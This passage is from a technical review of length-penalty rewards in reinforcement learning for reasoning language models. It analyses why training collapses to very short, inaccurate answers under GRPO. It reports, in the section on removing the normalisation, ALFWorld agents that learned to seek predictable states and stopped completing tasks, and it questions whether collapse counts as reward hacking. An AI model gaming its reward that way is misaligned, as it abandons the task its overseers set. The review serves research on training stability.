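To look for this effect, they tracked a diversity score on five-person puzzles every 50 steps. The score averages measures of variety in meaning, vocabulary and sentence structure. With Kimi's reward at a weight of 0.1, the score declined gradually over one pass through the training data. It held up under a modified reward that applied length pressure only to correct responses and ignored small differences in length, even though that reward had ten times the weight. The comparison supports their explanation but does not show that falling diversity caused the collapse, because very short responses leave little room for variety.

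They also call the collapse reward hacking, which usually means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. But the collapsed model earned a low reward. In the mathematics runs, a model that gets everything wrong earns at most −0.5 per response. A model that answers 47% of problems correctly, as DeepScaleR's did without a length reward, would average at least 0.6 under Kimi's reward if its responses followed the format. Comparisons among wrong answers had trained the collapsed model to the point where it no longer sampled anything better.

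### Adding the same reward later

When Yuan and colleagues ran ordinary training first and then added Kimi's reward, responses became 24% to 71% shorter than without it, and average accuracy changed by no more than three points. This is the strongest evidence that timing matters, but they do not report how long the later stage lasted. Part of the difference from applying the reward at the start may therefore come from training with it for less time.

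Early incompetence doesn't fully explain the collapse either, because DeepScaleR's starting model was already good at mathematics and still collapsed to 9 tokens. It may have collapsed because many of its first responses to hard problems exceeded the training limit of 8,192 tokens, so they were cut off and counted as wrong. When ordinary training came first, it reduced the average response on the test problems to 3,072 tokens, which would have made such failures rarer by the time the length reward was added.

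For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI developed a training method called Toggle, which alternates between phases with a limited token budget and phases of standard training without one. In k1.5, by contrast, the length penalty stayed on once it had started. Users are also to get some control over thinking effort with Kimi K3, whose launch post (Kimi, 2026) announced a default of maximum effort, with low- and high-effort modes to follow.

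### Short-RL's three conditions

Waiting until ordinary training has finished saves nothing on the training itself, where generating long responses is a large part of the cost. Yuan and colleagues wanted to shorten responses during the main run. Their method, Short-RL, keeps Kimi's formula but adds three conditions:

- The length term applies only to correct responses, and the shortest and longest lengths in the formula come from correct responses alone.
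- A correct response within a set distance of the shortest correct one gets the full +0.5. This tolerance is 200 tokens for the puzzles and 50 or 100 for mathematics.
- The length term is active only while the share of correct responses in the current batch is close to the highest share so far, within 5 percentage points in three set-ups and 2 in Open-Reasoner-Zero.

Under GRPO, all-wrong groups therefore no longer affect length, a neutrality that ShorterBetter's average target only approximates.

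Short-RL can be harsher than Kimi's formula on a correct response. In the mixed group above, the rewards become 0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the advantage of the 3,000-token correct response falls from +0.79 to zero. Kimi's formula compared its length with that of a 5,000-token wrong response. Short-RL leaves the wrong response out, so the 3,000-token response is the longest in the comparison and takes the full penalty.

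With the tolerance, the reward stops favoring shorter correct responses once all of those in a group are within 200 tokens of the shortest, because they then earn the same. Kimi's original formula keeps ranking them until their lengths are equal. However, the reward drops abruptly at the edge of the tolerance. If the correct responses have 600, 700 and 850 tokens, the first two earn +0.5 and the third earns −0.5, although it is only 50 tokens over the limit.

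The accuracy condition is weakest at the start of training. If the best batch so far has only 4% correct responses, no later batch can be more than 5 points worse, so the length term stays on. The only protection at that point is to restrict the length term to correct responses. Later, the condition may be stricter than it looks, because the puzzle batches contain only eight puzzles and a lucky draw of easy ones can set a record that ordinary batches don't come close to for some time. Yuan and colleagues found that the length term was often off early in training and came on more often as accuracy settled, while responses got shorter.

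### Results on puzzles and mathematics

Each entry in the table compares ordinary training with Short-RL.

| Training set-up | Accuracy | Average tokens during training | Average tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 79% → 93% | 1,477 → 889 | 2,632 → 535 |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2% → 48.0% | 2,523 → 1,692 | 3,072 → 1,700 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0% → 42.9% | 746 → 660 | 840 → 670 |
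| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2% → 43.9% | 703 → 554 | 791 → 620 |

Accuracy on the puzzles rose at every size, including from 70% to 87% with eight people. Fewer responses may have hit the 4,096-token limit, but that probably explains only a small part of the gain, since adding Kimi's reward later, rather than from the start, cut the average response to 763 tokens but raised accuracy only to 82%. Perhaps learning with shorter responses during the main run itself improved accuracy. The results include no repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the 14-point gain would recur.

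In mathematics, accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the 1.7-point gain on SimpleRL-Reason came from AIME, where the model solved six problems out of 30 instead of four. The savings during training were 33% for DeepScaleR, 21% for SimpleRL-Reason and only 11% for Open-Reasoner-Zero. In the last two set-ups, adding Kimi's reward later gave slightly shorter final responses than Short-RL at similar accuracy, so Short-RL's advantage there was the savings during training.

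### Which condition matters most

Yuan and colleagues added the conditions one at a time in training runs on the puzzles, with the weight fixed at 1, and tracked accuracy on five-person puzzles. Restricting the length term to correct responses alone prevented the severe early collapse. Adding the tolerance made training steadier, but accuracy still fluctuated. Adding the accuracy condition instead made the run more robust when accuracy dipped. Using all three conditions together gave the highest accuracy.

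In the full method, accuracy fell when they removed the tolerance, but changed little for tolerances between 100 and 300 tokens. Accuracy also fell when they widened the accuracy margin to 100 points, which leaves the length term on throughout training.

Every modified run included the restriction to correct responses, so the comparison does not show whether the accuracy condition could prevent collapse on its own. There is reason to doubt this, because under the formula the condition has no effect while accuracy is still below 5%. The restriction also removes the length penalty on wrong answers in mixed groups as well as in all-wrong ones, and it changes which responses set the shortest and longest lengths. The improvement is therefore consistent with the explanation based on all-wrong groups but does not prove it.

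Restricting the length reward to correct answers does not always prevent collapse. Arora and Zanette's reward also gives wrong answers no length term, and Yuan and colleagues used it as a comparison. In the early version of their preprint, with the length weight at 0.1, the SimpleRL-Reason model ended at 12 tokens and 11.7% accuracy. Groups in which every answer was wrong cannot have caused that collapse directly, because their answers received no length term. After Yuan and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.02, the model ended at 532 tokens and 32.2% accuracy, still well below the 42.2% reached with ordinary training.

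## Penalising the length of wrong answers: eleven rewards compared on one model

Short-RL changed several parts of Kimi's reward at once, so it left open whether length pressure on wrong answers causes collapse. Lee and colleagues tested this by training one model under eleven rewards with all other settings the same. They conclude that any continuous length penalty on wrong answers, however small, eventually ruins training. Seven of the ten runs whose results they print collapsed. But most of the formulas behind those runs do not penalise long wrong answers, so it is less certain that such a penalty caused the collapses.

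### The set-up

The model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters and already reasons at length before training. Lee and colleagues trained it with GRPO for 1,200 steps on about 15,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per group and a limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens. Every 200 steps they tested it on MATH-500 with a limit of 16,384 tokens. They write most of their rewards as versions of one formula:

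r = c + α × c × (1 − ℓ/L) − β × (1 − c) × (1 − ℓ/L) + format point

Here c is correctness (1 or 0), ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is the limit of 8,192, and a correctly formatted response earns the format point. The weight α sets the bonus for short correct answers, and β is meant to set the length penalty on wrong ones. These definitions differ from those of α and β in ShorterBetter.

The paper counts a run as collapsed when the average reasoning length on MATH-500 drops below 500 tokens while accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more.

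### Four values of β

In the cleanest comparison, α stays at 0.3 and only β changes. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with 5,553 tokens per response. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens, and an asterisk marks the first checkpoint that Lee and colleagues label as collapsing.

| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
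| 200 | 86.2%, 5,142 | 87.8%, 4,753 | 89.2%, 4,666 | 88.0%, 4,793 | 88.2%, 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634* | 76.0%, 1,598* | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832* | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8%, 2,571 | 55.8%, 984 | 62.4%, 881 | 56.0%, 594 | 67.8%, 1,392* |
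| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

All three runs with a positive β collapsed, even the one in which β was a thirtieth of α. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sharp boundary between zero and any positive value, but one of the two runs at β = 0 also collapsed. Up to step 800, that run is hard to distinguish from the run at β = 0.01. It differs more from the other β = 0 run, even though only the random seed changed between them.

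The collapse began later as β increased, at steps 600, 800 and 1,000. Lee and colleagues expect a larger β to speed up shortening in general and attribute the irregular timing to chance early in training. Chance is possible with one run per value, but at steps 200, 400 and 600 the responses get longer with each increase in β, the opposite of what a length penalty should do.

Accuracy falls as answers get shorter, and the pattern is similar in every column. All fourteen checkpoints above 2,500 tokens score at least 86.2%, and all fifteen below 2,000 tokens score at most 83.8%. The only checkpoint in between is the last one of the "stable" run, at 2,255 tokens and 84.4%, after accuracy dropped 3.4 points in 200 steps. That run may have been undergoing the same collapse more slowly when training ended.

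The β = 0.10 run fits the definition of collapse poorly. Its average length never fell below 1,392 tokens at any checkpoint. That count includes the final response, which would have to take up about 900 tokens for the reasoning to be under 500. Even so, the run's accuracy of 66% clearly shows that training damaged the model.

Unlike the Kimi runs, none of these runs approached zero length. Two recovered slightly at the end. At β = 0.05, for example, responses grew from 594 to 991 tokens between steps 1,000 and 1,200, and accuracy rose from 56.0% to 61.8%. Groups that mix right and wrong answers could produce such a recovery, because a longer correct response still scores higher than a shorter wrong one.

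### The plain penalty, and losses that MATH-500 hides

Lee and colleagues also trained with a plain length penalty, r = c − 0.3 × ℓ/L, which applies equally to right and wrong answers. This run produced the shortest responses of all. The table compares it with the surviving β = 0 run, a run rewarded for correctness alone, and ACOER, their proposed fix. The correctness-only figures come from step 1,000 and the other trained models' figures from step 1,200.

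| Reward | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8%, 5,553 | 76.4%, 7,958 | 30.0%, 13,298 | 55.3%, 9,579 |
| Correctness only | 88.8%, 4,091 | 77.6%, 6,277 | 33.3%, 11,836 | 56.2%, 7,982 |
| β = 0, surviving run | 84.4%, 2,255 | 70.9%, 4,149 | 10.0%, 8,191 | 33.2%, 4,767 |
| Plain penalty | 68.0%, 561 | 40.2%, 965 | 0.0%, 1,810 | 32.5%, 1,222 |
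| ACOER | 88.4%, 2,134 | 78.1%, 3,509 | 36.7%, 8,922 | 55.3%, 5,177 |

With the plain penalty, responses on MATH-500 became 90% shorter and accuracy fell by about 21 points. On AIME 2025, the model went from solving nine of the 30 problems to solving none. At step 400, the same run still scored 86.8% on MATH-500 and 30% on AIME, with 41% fewer tokens on MATH-500, so a developer who stopped there would have reported that the method worked well.

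The surviving β = 0 run is stable only by the MATH-500 definition. On that test it lost 4.4 points, or 5% of the problems it used to solve. On OlympiadBench it lost 22.1 points, or 40% of them, and ended within a point of the run trained with the plain penalty. On AIME it went from solving nine of 30 problems to three, which could partly be luck, but the loss on OlympiadBench's 674 problems is far too large for that. MATH-500 contains many problems that need little reasoning, so its average changes late and only slightly.

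Short responses alone do not explain the OlympiadBench loss. ACOER's responses there are only 9% longer than those of the β = 0 run, yet ACOER had no such loss. The β = 0 model may have shortened its reasoning on problems that needed it, or it may have stopped presenting some answers in a form that the checker accepts. Readers could tell which from sample responses, but Lee and colleagues include none.

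### The explanation, and how large its forces are

Lee and colleagues trace the collapse to two effects of GRPO's normalisation. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the gap between their rewards sets the standard deviation, at about 0.4 to 0.5. A length penalty on a wrong answer is small beside that gap, but it always favours shorter answers, and its effect adds up over hundreds of steps. In all-wrong groups only length varies, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences. They argue that as the lengths in such a group converge, the advantage grows towards infinity, and the resulting "explosive" updates pull the model towards zero length.

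The steady pressure at β = 0.01 is very weak. In a group where 70% of the responses are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.46. A difference of 4,000 tokens between two wrong answers then changes the reward by 0.005 and the advantage by 0.01. The same difference between two correct answers, with α at 0.3, changes the advantage by 0.32. In mixed groups, the length pressure is therefore thirty times as strong on correct answers as on wrong ones.

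The infinite advantage comes from an error in the proof. For two wrong answers, Lee and colleagues correctly find an advantage of 1 in magnitude. They then write it as the difference in length divided by twice the standard deviation of the lengths, and let the standard deviation shrink to zero while holding the difference fixed. With two responses, the standard deviation is half the difference, so both shrink together and the advantage stays at 1. With sixteen responses, the advantage cannot exceed about 3.9, which it reaches only if fifteen responses earn the same reward and one earns a different one. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives the matching limit for the other common definition of the standard deviation, (n − 1)/√n, which is 3.75 for sixteen responses.

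The problem is less dramatic once the argument is corrected, but it is still real. When every answer in a group is wrong, neither a smaller penalty weight nor more similar answer lengths weaken the push toward shorter answers. More similar lengths also make the updates noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the GRPO update for a single problem. For a given amount of reward noise, this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

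How much this matters depends on how often all-wrong groups occur. Lee and colleagues calculate that 2.8% of groups are all wrong when the model solves a problem 20% of the time. They give the hardest level of MATH as an example, but the untrained model scored 78.4% on that level. That average can still combine many problems that the model nearly always solves with a few that it almost never does. At a success rate of 5%, 44% of groups are all wrong, so a small set of very hard problems could account for most of the all-wrong groups.

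### Most of the printed rewards do not penalise long wrong answers

The explanation also holds only if wrong answers earn less as they get longer, but under the main formula they earn more. A wrong answer gets −β × (1 − ℓ/L), which rises from −β with no reasoning to 0 at the length limit. The proof instead assumes a reward of −β × ℓ, which falls as the answer gets longer. The table omits the format point because it is the same for every reward listed.

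| Reward | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answers do better if | Result on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 1 + 0.3 × (1 − ℓ/L) | 0 | length is irrelevant | one of two runs collapsed |
| β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 | 1 + 0.3 × (1 − ℓ/L) | −β × (1 − ℓ/L) | longer | all three collapsed |
| Plain penalty | 1 − 0.3 × ℓ/L | −0.3 × ℓ/L | shorter | 68.0%, 561 tokens |
| GRPO-LEAD | e^(−ℓ/L) | −1 | length is irrelevant | 55.8%, 1,005 tokens |
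| ReCut | 1 / length | −1 / length | longer | 65.6%, 943 tokens |

Lee and colleagues classify the last four rows (six runs) as methods that apply length pressure to wrong answers. But of these rewards as printed, only the plain penalty favours shorter wrong answers. GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer the same reward of −1, whatever its length, yet it ended with the lowest accuracy in the table.

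Both borrowed rewards also differ from their originals. In *GRPO-LEAD*, Zhang and Zuo (2025) give a correct answer a reward of exp(−0.05 × z), where z is how many standard deviations its length is from the average for correct answers to the same problem. An answer two standard deviations too long gets 0.90. Lee and colleagues' version penalises length much more heavily, giving a correct answer 0.89 at 1,000 tokens and 0.48 at 6,000. Zhang and Zuo also trained larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and stopped their 7B runs after about 200 steps.

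*ReCUT* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the ReCut reward to choose between a long and a short continuation at each step of reasoning, when collecting examples for a kind of training other than GRPO. The reward is designed to favour longer wrong answers, since a wrong answer may need more reasoning to put right.

Under GRPO, the ReCut reward strongly penalises length in correct answers. Suppose a group has correct responses of 1,000, 1,000 and 4,000 tokens and a wrong one of 4,000. The long correct response gets an advantage of −0.47, so training discourages it, whereas the β = 0 reward would give it +0.44. The format point is worth 1, while a correct answer of 1,000 tokens earns 0.001, so a single badly formatted response in a group can leave correctness with almost no effect on the advantages.

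### A misprint, or pressure on correct answers

A misprint may explain why the formulas don't match the explanation. In the proof, Lee and colleagues state that the reward for wrong answers falls with length, and the code may have done that. The ACOER formula contains a similar slip. It adds the format point only to wrong answers, which would make a well-formatted wrong answer worth as much as a correct one without a bonus, but they state elsewhere that the format point applies to every reward.

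The other possibility is that the formulas are right and length pressure on correct answers was the main cause of the collapses. Several results fit this better. A reward for longer wrong answers would delay the collapse, and the collapse did come later as β grew. The second β = 0 run collapsed with no length term on wrong answers, and so did GRPO-LEAD, if its printed formula is accurate. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-8B also collapsed when only correct answers had a length reward.

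All-correct groups could supply that pressure. In such a group the weight α cancels, just as β does in an all-wrong one, and the shortest answer always ranks first. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, 44% of its groups of sixteen are all correct, and at 99% this rises to 85%. A model that starts at 88.8% on MATH-500 probably meets many such problems in training. Shortening its reasoning on them doesn't reduce accuracy at first, because much of that reasoning is surplus, but the model can then also shorten its reasoning on problems that need it. This would explain the long healthy phase down to about 2,500 tokens and the steep losses below 2,000.

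Comparing the plain penalty with β = 0 is the fairest test of length pressure on wrong answers. Both subtract 0.3 × ℓ/L from the reward for a correct answer, and the main difference is that the plain penalty also subtracts it for wrong answers. The plain penalty collapsed in its only run, and β = 0 collapsed in one of two. These are too few runs to distinguish the two rewards, although the plain penalty ended with shorter responses.

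The paper's totals are also hard to reconcile. Lee and colleagues describe eleven configurations, but they report that training collapsed with 8 of 8 methods that put continuous length pressure on wrong answers and with 1 of 6 others, which makes fourteen. A repeated seed accounts for only part of the difference. The results they print show collapse in 6 of 6 methods with that pressure and 1 of 4 without it.

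### Taking out the division

If dividing by the standard deviation causes the collapse, then a run that keeps the length term but drops the division should not collapse. Lee and colleagues did not try this, but Wang ran the equivalent test with another kind of extra reward. Wang used language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters as agents in environments such as ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agents earned a large reward for completing the task and a small one for improving their predictions of what they would observe next.

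In groups where every attempt failed, the attempts differed only in the small reward and an equally small penalty for invalid actions. On ALFWorld, the agents learned to seek out situations they could predict perfectly, and stopped completing tasks. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to success rates of 1% or less. When Wang removed only the division, the success rate returned to the level of ordinary training.

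This is strong evidence that the division can make a tiny reward destructive when failures are common. It does not show that the same thing happened to Qwen3-1.7B, which solved most of its test problems from the start. Removing the division may also do little harm. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that training without it improved both the quality and the variety of responses when rewards were finely graded and noisy, and made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

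### Why a cut-off behaves differently

Lee and colleagues argue that a penalty with a single cut-off is safe even for wrong answers, because the reward is flat on either side of the cut-off and so has no gradient with respect to length. They give neither a formula nor results for such a run. Their reasoning does not fit GRPO, which compares the rewards of sampled responses and never differentiates the reward itself. If a wrong answer loses 0.1 for exceeding 2,000 tokens, and eight of sixteen wrong answers exceed it, the long ones get advantages of −1 and the short ones +1. This favours short answers as strongly as any continuous penalty would.

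A cut-off is safer than a continuous penalty because length stops affecting the reward once every response is under 2,000 tokens, whereas a continuous penalty keeps favouring shorter responses. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which pays 1 for a correct answer within the limit and 0 for everything else. With a suitable training objective, this rule can match the best available trade-offs between accuracy and length. If every response in a group is wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. Too tight a limit can still reduce accuracy, as Liu and colleagues found at 4,096 tokens.

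### Reward variance as a warning sign

To detect a collapse before accuracy falls, Lee and colleagues suggest watching a figure that their training software logs. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the software's documentation, defines it as the share of responses in groups where every response received the same reward. Lee and colleagues report that this share stayed below 0.35 in stable runs, while in collapsing runs it passed 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy dropped.

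This is hard to reconcile with the rewards. When a length term applies to every response, a group has zero spread only if all sixteen responses earn the same reward, which in practice means that they have exactly the same length. This is unlikely to have happened in over half the groups while responses still ran to thousands of tokens. Under β = 0, where wrong answers have no length term, the figure mostly counts groups in which every answer was wrong. More than half of the groups would then have been all wrong while the model still scored about 88% on MATH-500, which is possible only if the training problems were much harder for it.

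Groups whose rewards are all equal contribute no gradient, so they cannot drive a collapse. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, a guide to training image models with a related algorithm, treats a share of such groups that stays above 0.5 as a sign that rewards have saturated or that the problems are too easy or too hard. The groups that can drive a collapse have a small spread in reward that comes entirely from length, so this share doesn't count them.

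It would be more informative to track the share of all-wrong and all-correct groups and how much of the reward's spread comes from the length term. Wang proposes a similar monitor for prediction rewards but did not log the data it needs. A simpler warning rule in the same study predicted all three collapses Wang tested it on, 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

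### ACOER, the proposed repair

Lee and colleagues designed ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward) to prevent collapse through wrong answers and through correct ones. It has three parts:

- Only correct answers earn a bonus for brevity.
- The bonus depends on a moving budget, set at 85% of the recent average length of correct answers and never below 512 tokens. An answer that uses the whole budget earns no bonus, and shorter ones earn more, with diminishing returns.
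- The weight on the bonus starts at 0.02 and may range from 0.01 to 0.5. After 200 steps it begins to grow by 2% at a time, but it shrinks by 5% whenever average accuracy has dropped by two points or more over the last 100 steps.

If the weight changes at every step, as the formula implies, it can rise from 0.02 to its maximum in about 163 steps and fall from there to its minimum in about 76. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) had already proposed a length penalty that weakens when accuracy falls, and Short-RL switches its length term off when accuracy dips.

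On MATH-500, ACOER used 62% fewer tokens than the original model for almost the same accuracy. It scored 88.4%, while the surviving β = 0 run scored 84.4% at about the same length. Its accuracy also held up on the three harder tests.

| MATH-500 level | Accuracy before and after | Average tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 97.7% → 97.7% | 2,814 → 603 |
| 2 | 95.6% → 96.7% | 3,266 → 845 |
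| 3 | 91.4% → 92.4% | 4,374 → 1,580 |
| 4 | 89.8% → 90.6% | 6,062 → 2,071 |
| 5 (hardest) | 78.4% → 74.6% | 8,404 → 3,986 |

The fall at level 5 is probably chance rather than early underthinking hidden by a steady average. It amounts to five of the 134 problems at that level, and the gains at levels 2, 3 and 4 are one problem each. MATH-Hard is a more reliable test because it has 1,324 hard problems from the same source, and ACOER's accuracy on it rose from 76.4% to 78.1%.

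Lee and colleagues ran ACOER only once. The fixed reward with β = 0 survived one run in two, so a single survival is weak evidence that ACOER's additions helped prevent collapse. The results also do not show what each of the three parts contributes, and there are reasons to doubt two of those parts.

The adjustable weight has almost no effect in all-correct groups, because it cancels there. If accuracy falls and the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.01, the pressure to shorten answers eases in mixed groups, but the reward still favours the shortest answer at full strength in all-correct groups.

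The moving budget may even add to the pressure to shorten responses. When the reward divides by a fixed limit, saving 100 tokens adds the same amount to the reward at any length, although Lee and colleagues argue that the bonuses for small savings grow as responses shrink. With the moving budget, the same saving adds about four times as much when the budget is 1,000 tokens as when it is 4,000, for a response at the same fraction of the budget. And since the budget is always 15% below the recent average, the model never reaches a length at which the reward stops favouring shorter responses.

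The printed formula for the bonus is also undefined when a correct answer is more than about 2% longer than the recent average, because it then takes the logarithm of a negative number. Many correct answers must be longer than that, so the code presumably caps the value. Where the cap is set determines whether long correct answers lose reward or only miss the bonus.

### An ablation in which responses grew longer

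*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also extended a length reward from correct answers to all answers, but got the opposite change in length. Its method trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on groups of twelve responses. The model writes three of these in full. The other nine come from cutting each full response after 25%, 50% and 75% of its reasoning and adding a sentence that tells the model to answer at once.

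The figures are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| No length reward | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Length reward for correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| Length reward for all answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |

Extending the reward to wrong answers lowered accuracy by 3.1 points and eliminated nearly all of the shortening. Training did not collapse, and accuracy stayed above that of the untrained model.

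Han and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, because a short wrong answer can earn about as much as a long correct one, which weakens the incentive to shorten correct answers. With their weights, the short wrong answer can even earn more. The longest correct answer in a group earns 1.05 in total, and the shortest wrong answer earns 1.29 if wrong answers get the same length reward. That can explain the lower accuracy, but not why responses ended up longer than with no length reward, since short answers of both kinds now earned more.

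Part of the explanation may be that the set-up is very sensitive. Han and colleagues also tried other weights with the correct-only reward. When they raised the weight on correctness from 0.9 to 1.5, responses averaged 4,547 tokens. A run with a length weight of 1.5 and a correctness weight of 1.0 ended at 4,482, although it should have favoured short answers more strongly. Both are close to the 4,658 tokens of the run that rewarded all answers. There appears to have been only one run per setting, so the increase in that run may be due as much to unstable training as to the treatment of wrong answers.

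Several differences could explain why Han and colleagues saw no collapse. Their training may have been too short, since it lasted only 100 steps and Lee and colleagues' runs still looked healthy at step 400, although the two studies' steps may differ in size. Han and colleagues also built on DAPO, and if they kept its filter, it removed the groups in which length alone decides the ranking before they could affect training.

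Truncated responses also change which answers a reward for brevity favours. Wrong answers tend to be long in ordinary sampling, but cutting the reasoning early produces many short ones, so rewarding brevity no longer favours correctness. In a pilot test with a 7-billion-parameter model, fewer than half of the originally correct answers were still correct when only the first quarter of the reasoning was kept. A correct-only reward discourages the model from stopping this early, but much of that effect is lost if wrong answers are also rewarded for brevity.

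## Rewarding brevity only in correct answers: a collapse on Qwen3-8B

When a length reward applies only to correct answers, length doesn't affect the reward in groups where every answer is wrong. Even so, one of the two runs in which Lee and colleagues used such a reward collapsed. Dai, Liu and Si had already seen such a collapse in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*. Their reward gave every correct answer more than any wrong one, yet the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by more than half. Researchers disagree about whether the reward or the training algorithm causes these collapses.

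### The reward and the run

Dai and colleagues trained the model with GRPO and a version of Arora and Zanette's reward. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

r = 1 − 0.2 × S(z)

Here z is the response's length minus the average length of the correct responses in its group, divided by the standard deviation of those lengths. S is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A correct response of average length gets a reward of 0.9, a very short one gets nearly 1, and a very long one gets just over 0.8.

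Dai and colleagues had the model attempt questions from a large mathematics collection eight times each, then trained it on those it solved two to six times. Each training step used 128 problems with 16 responses per problem. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps.

The table compares the original model with three trained versions. Dai and colleagues trained two with the same penalty, stopping one early and training the other for as many steps as the third, which uses GRPO-λ, their proposed fix. Each cell gives accuracy and average tokens, except in the last row, which gives length as a share of the original model's.

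| Test | Before training | Penalty, stopped early | Penalty, collapsed | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 95.4%, 2,370 | 95.4%, 1,323 | 94.6%, 250 | 95.5%, 1,114 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 55.6%, 8,741 | 55.4%, 4,930 | 53.8%, 732 | 56.8%, 4,872 |
| MATH-500 | 93.4%, 5,577 | 94.2%, 2,874 | 86.0%, 507 | 96.0%, 2,990 |
| AMC 2023 | 91.3%, 9,452 | 92.8%, 4,933 | 75.9%, 874 | 94.4%, 4,751 |
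| AIME 2024 | 74.1%, 15,326 | 71.9%, 9,266 | 32.1%, 2,037 | 74.4%, 8,714 |
| Average | 81.9%, 100% | 81.9%, 55.3% | 68.5%, 10.1% | 83.4%, 52.7% |

When training was stopped early, the plain penalty nearly halved the length of responses without lowering average accuracy. With more training, responses shrank to between 8% and 13% of their original length on every test, but the loss in accuracy ranged from 0.8 points on GSM8K to 42 points on AIME. The collapsed model still reasoned, writing about 2,000 tokens per AIME problem, but this was too little for hard problems.

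GPQA is the exception among the harder tests, losing only 1.8 points. Dai and colleagues group it with the simpler tasks, but its starting accuracy of 55.6% suggests it isn't simple. A more likely reason for the small loss is that its multiple-choice questions depend more on knowledge than on long reasoning.

### How a reward that favours correct answers can lower accuracy

Under this reward, any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one. But training changes how the model tends to respond, and a tendency toward shorter answers can raise the average reward even if more of them are wrong.

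Suppose the model sometimes works through a problem at length and sometimes briefly, and its correct responses are split evenly between the two. The short correct responses then have a z of −1 and receive a reward of 0.946, and the long ones have a z of +1 and receive 0.854. If the long approach succeeds 80% of the time, its average reward is 0.683. If the brief approach succeeds only 74% of the time, its average reward is still higher, at 0.700. In this example, the brief approach has the higher average reward as long as it succeeds more than about 90% as often as the long one.

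That loss might be acceptable if it happened only once. However, z compares each response's length with the lengths of the model's current correct responses. Once the brief approach becomes normal, it earns about 0.9, and only an even briefer one earns 0.946. The model could then lose another tenth of its success rate, and seven such rounds would halve it. Because the reward divides by the spread in lengths, the pressure to shorten responses stays the same whether correct responses differ by 3,000 tokens or by 30.

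When every response in a group is correct, the weight of 0.2 cancels, so it no longer limits the pressure to shorten responses. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LEAD* that the length penalty then drives the update at full strength, whatever weight the developer intended. For example, in a group of sixteen with four short correct responses, four long correct ones and eight wrong ones, the short correct responses have an advantage 0.20 higher than the long correct ones. If all sixteen are correct, half short and half long, the gap is 2, ten times as large.

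All-correct groups come mostly from easy problems, so those problems would determine how quickly answers get shorter, and accuracy would fall on hard ones. This may have happened in the runs by Lee and colleagues, and it would explain why length fell by a similar proportion on every test while the change in accuracy varied.

Dai and colleagues did not report how many groups were all correct, so this account is inferred from the formula. They do mention that overly easy training data made the chain of thought collapse quickly, which fits the account, but they give no figures. Their choice of problems counts against it, at least early in training, because a model that solves a problem 75% of the time gets all sixteen answers right in only 1% of groups. Ordinary GRPO training raised average test accuracy only from 81.9% to 82.3%, so it is not clear that all-correct groups became common within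 40 steps. The repeated small trades in mixed groups may have caused much of the early damage.

### A model with length pressure only in all-correct groups

Better evidence that all-correct groups can shorten reasoning comes from a very different model. In *Learning When to Stop*, Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to reason through school word problems by feeding its internal state back into itself instead of writing words. A small added component determined when the model stopped reasoning and answered.

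They first tried a length penalty that applied only to correct answers and averaged zero across them. They expected this to protect accuracy, because the model could then raise a group's total reward only by getting more answers right. Accuracy still fell as the model's reasoning got shorter, but the paper does not report by how much. Centring the penalty on zero makes no difference in an all-correct group, because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean reward.

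The final design penalises length only in groups where every answer is correct, with a weight of 0.0001. In groups with both correct and incorrect answers, it gives longer correct answers a bonus, with a weight of 0.1. The penalty in all-correct groups therefore probably produced most of the shortening.

Ning and colleagues trained two versions of the model this way. In one, average reasoning length fell from 8.0 to 3.8 tokens and accuracy stayed at about 50%. In the other, it fell from 10.3 to 3.9 tokens and accuracy dropped from 51.4% to 48.1%. The tiny weight did not prevent this, presumably because it cancels in all-correct groups. The model is small and its reasoning is very short, so the result may not apply to models that write thousands of tokens.

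### When training discourages a correct answer

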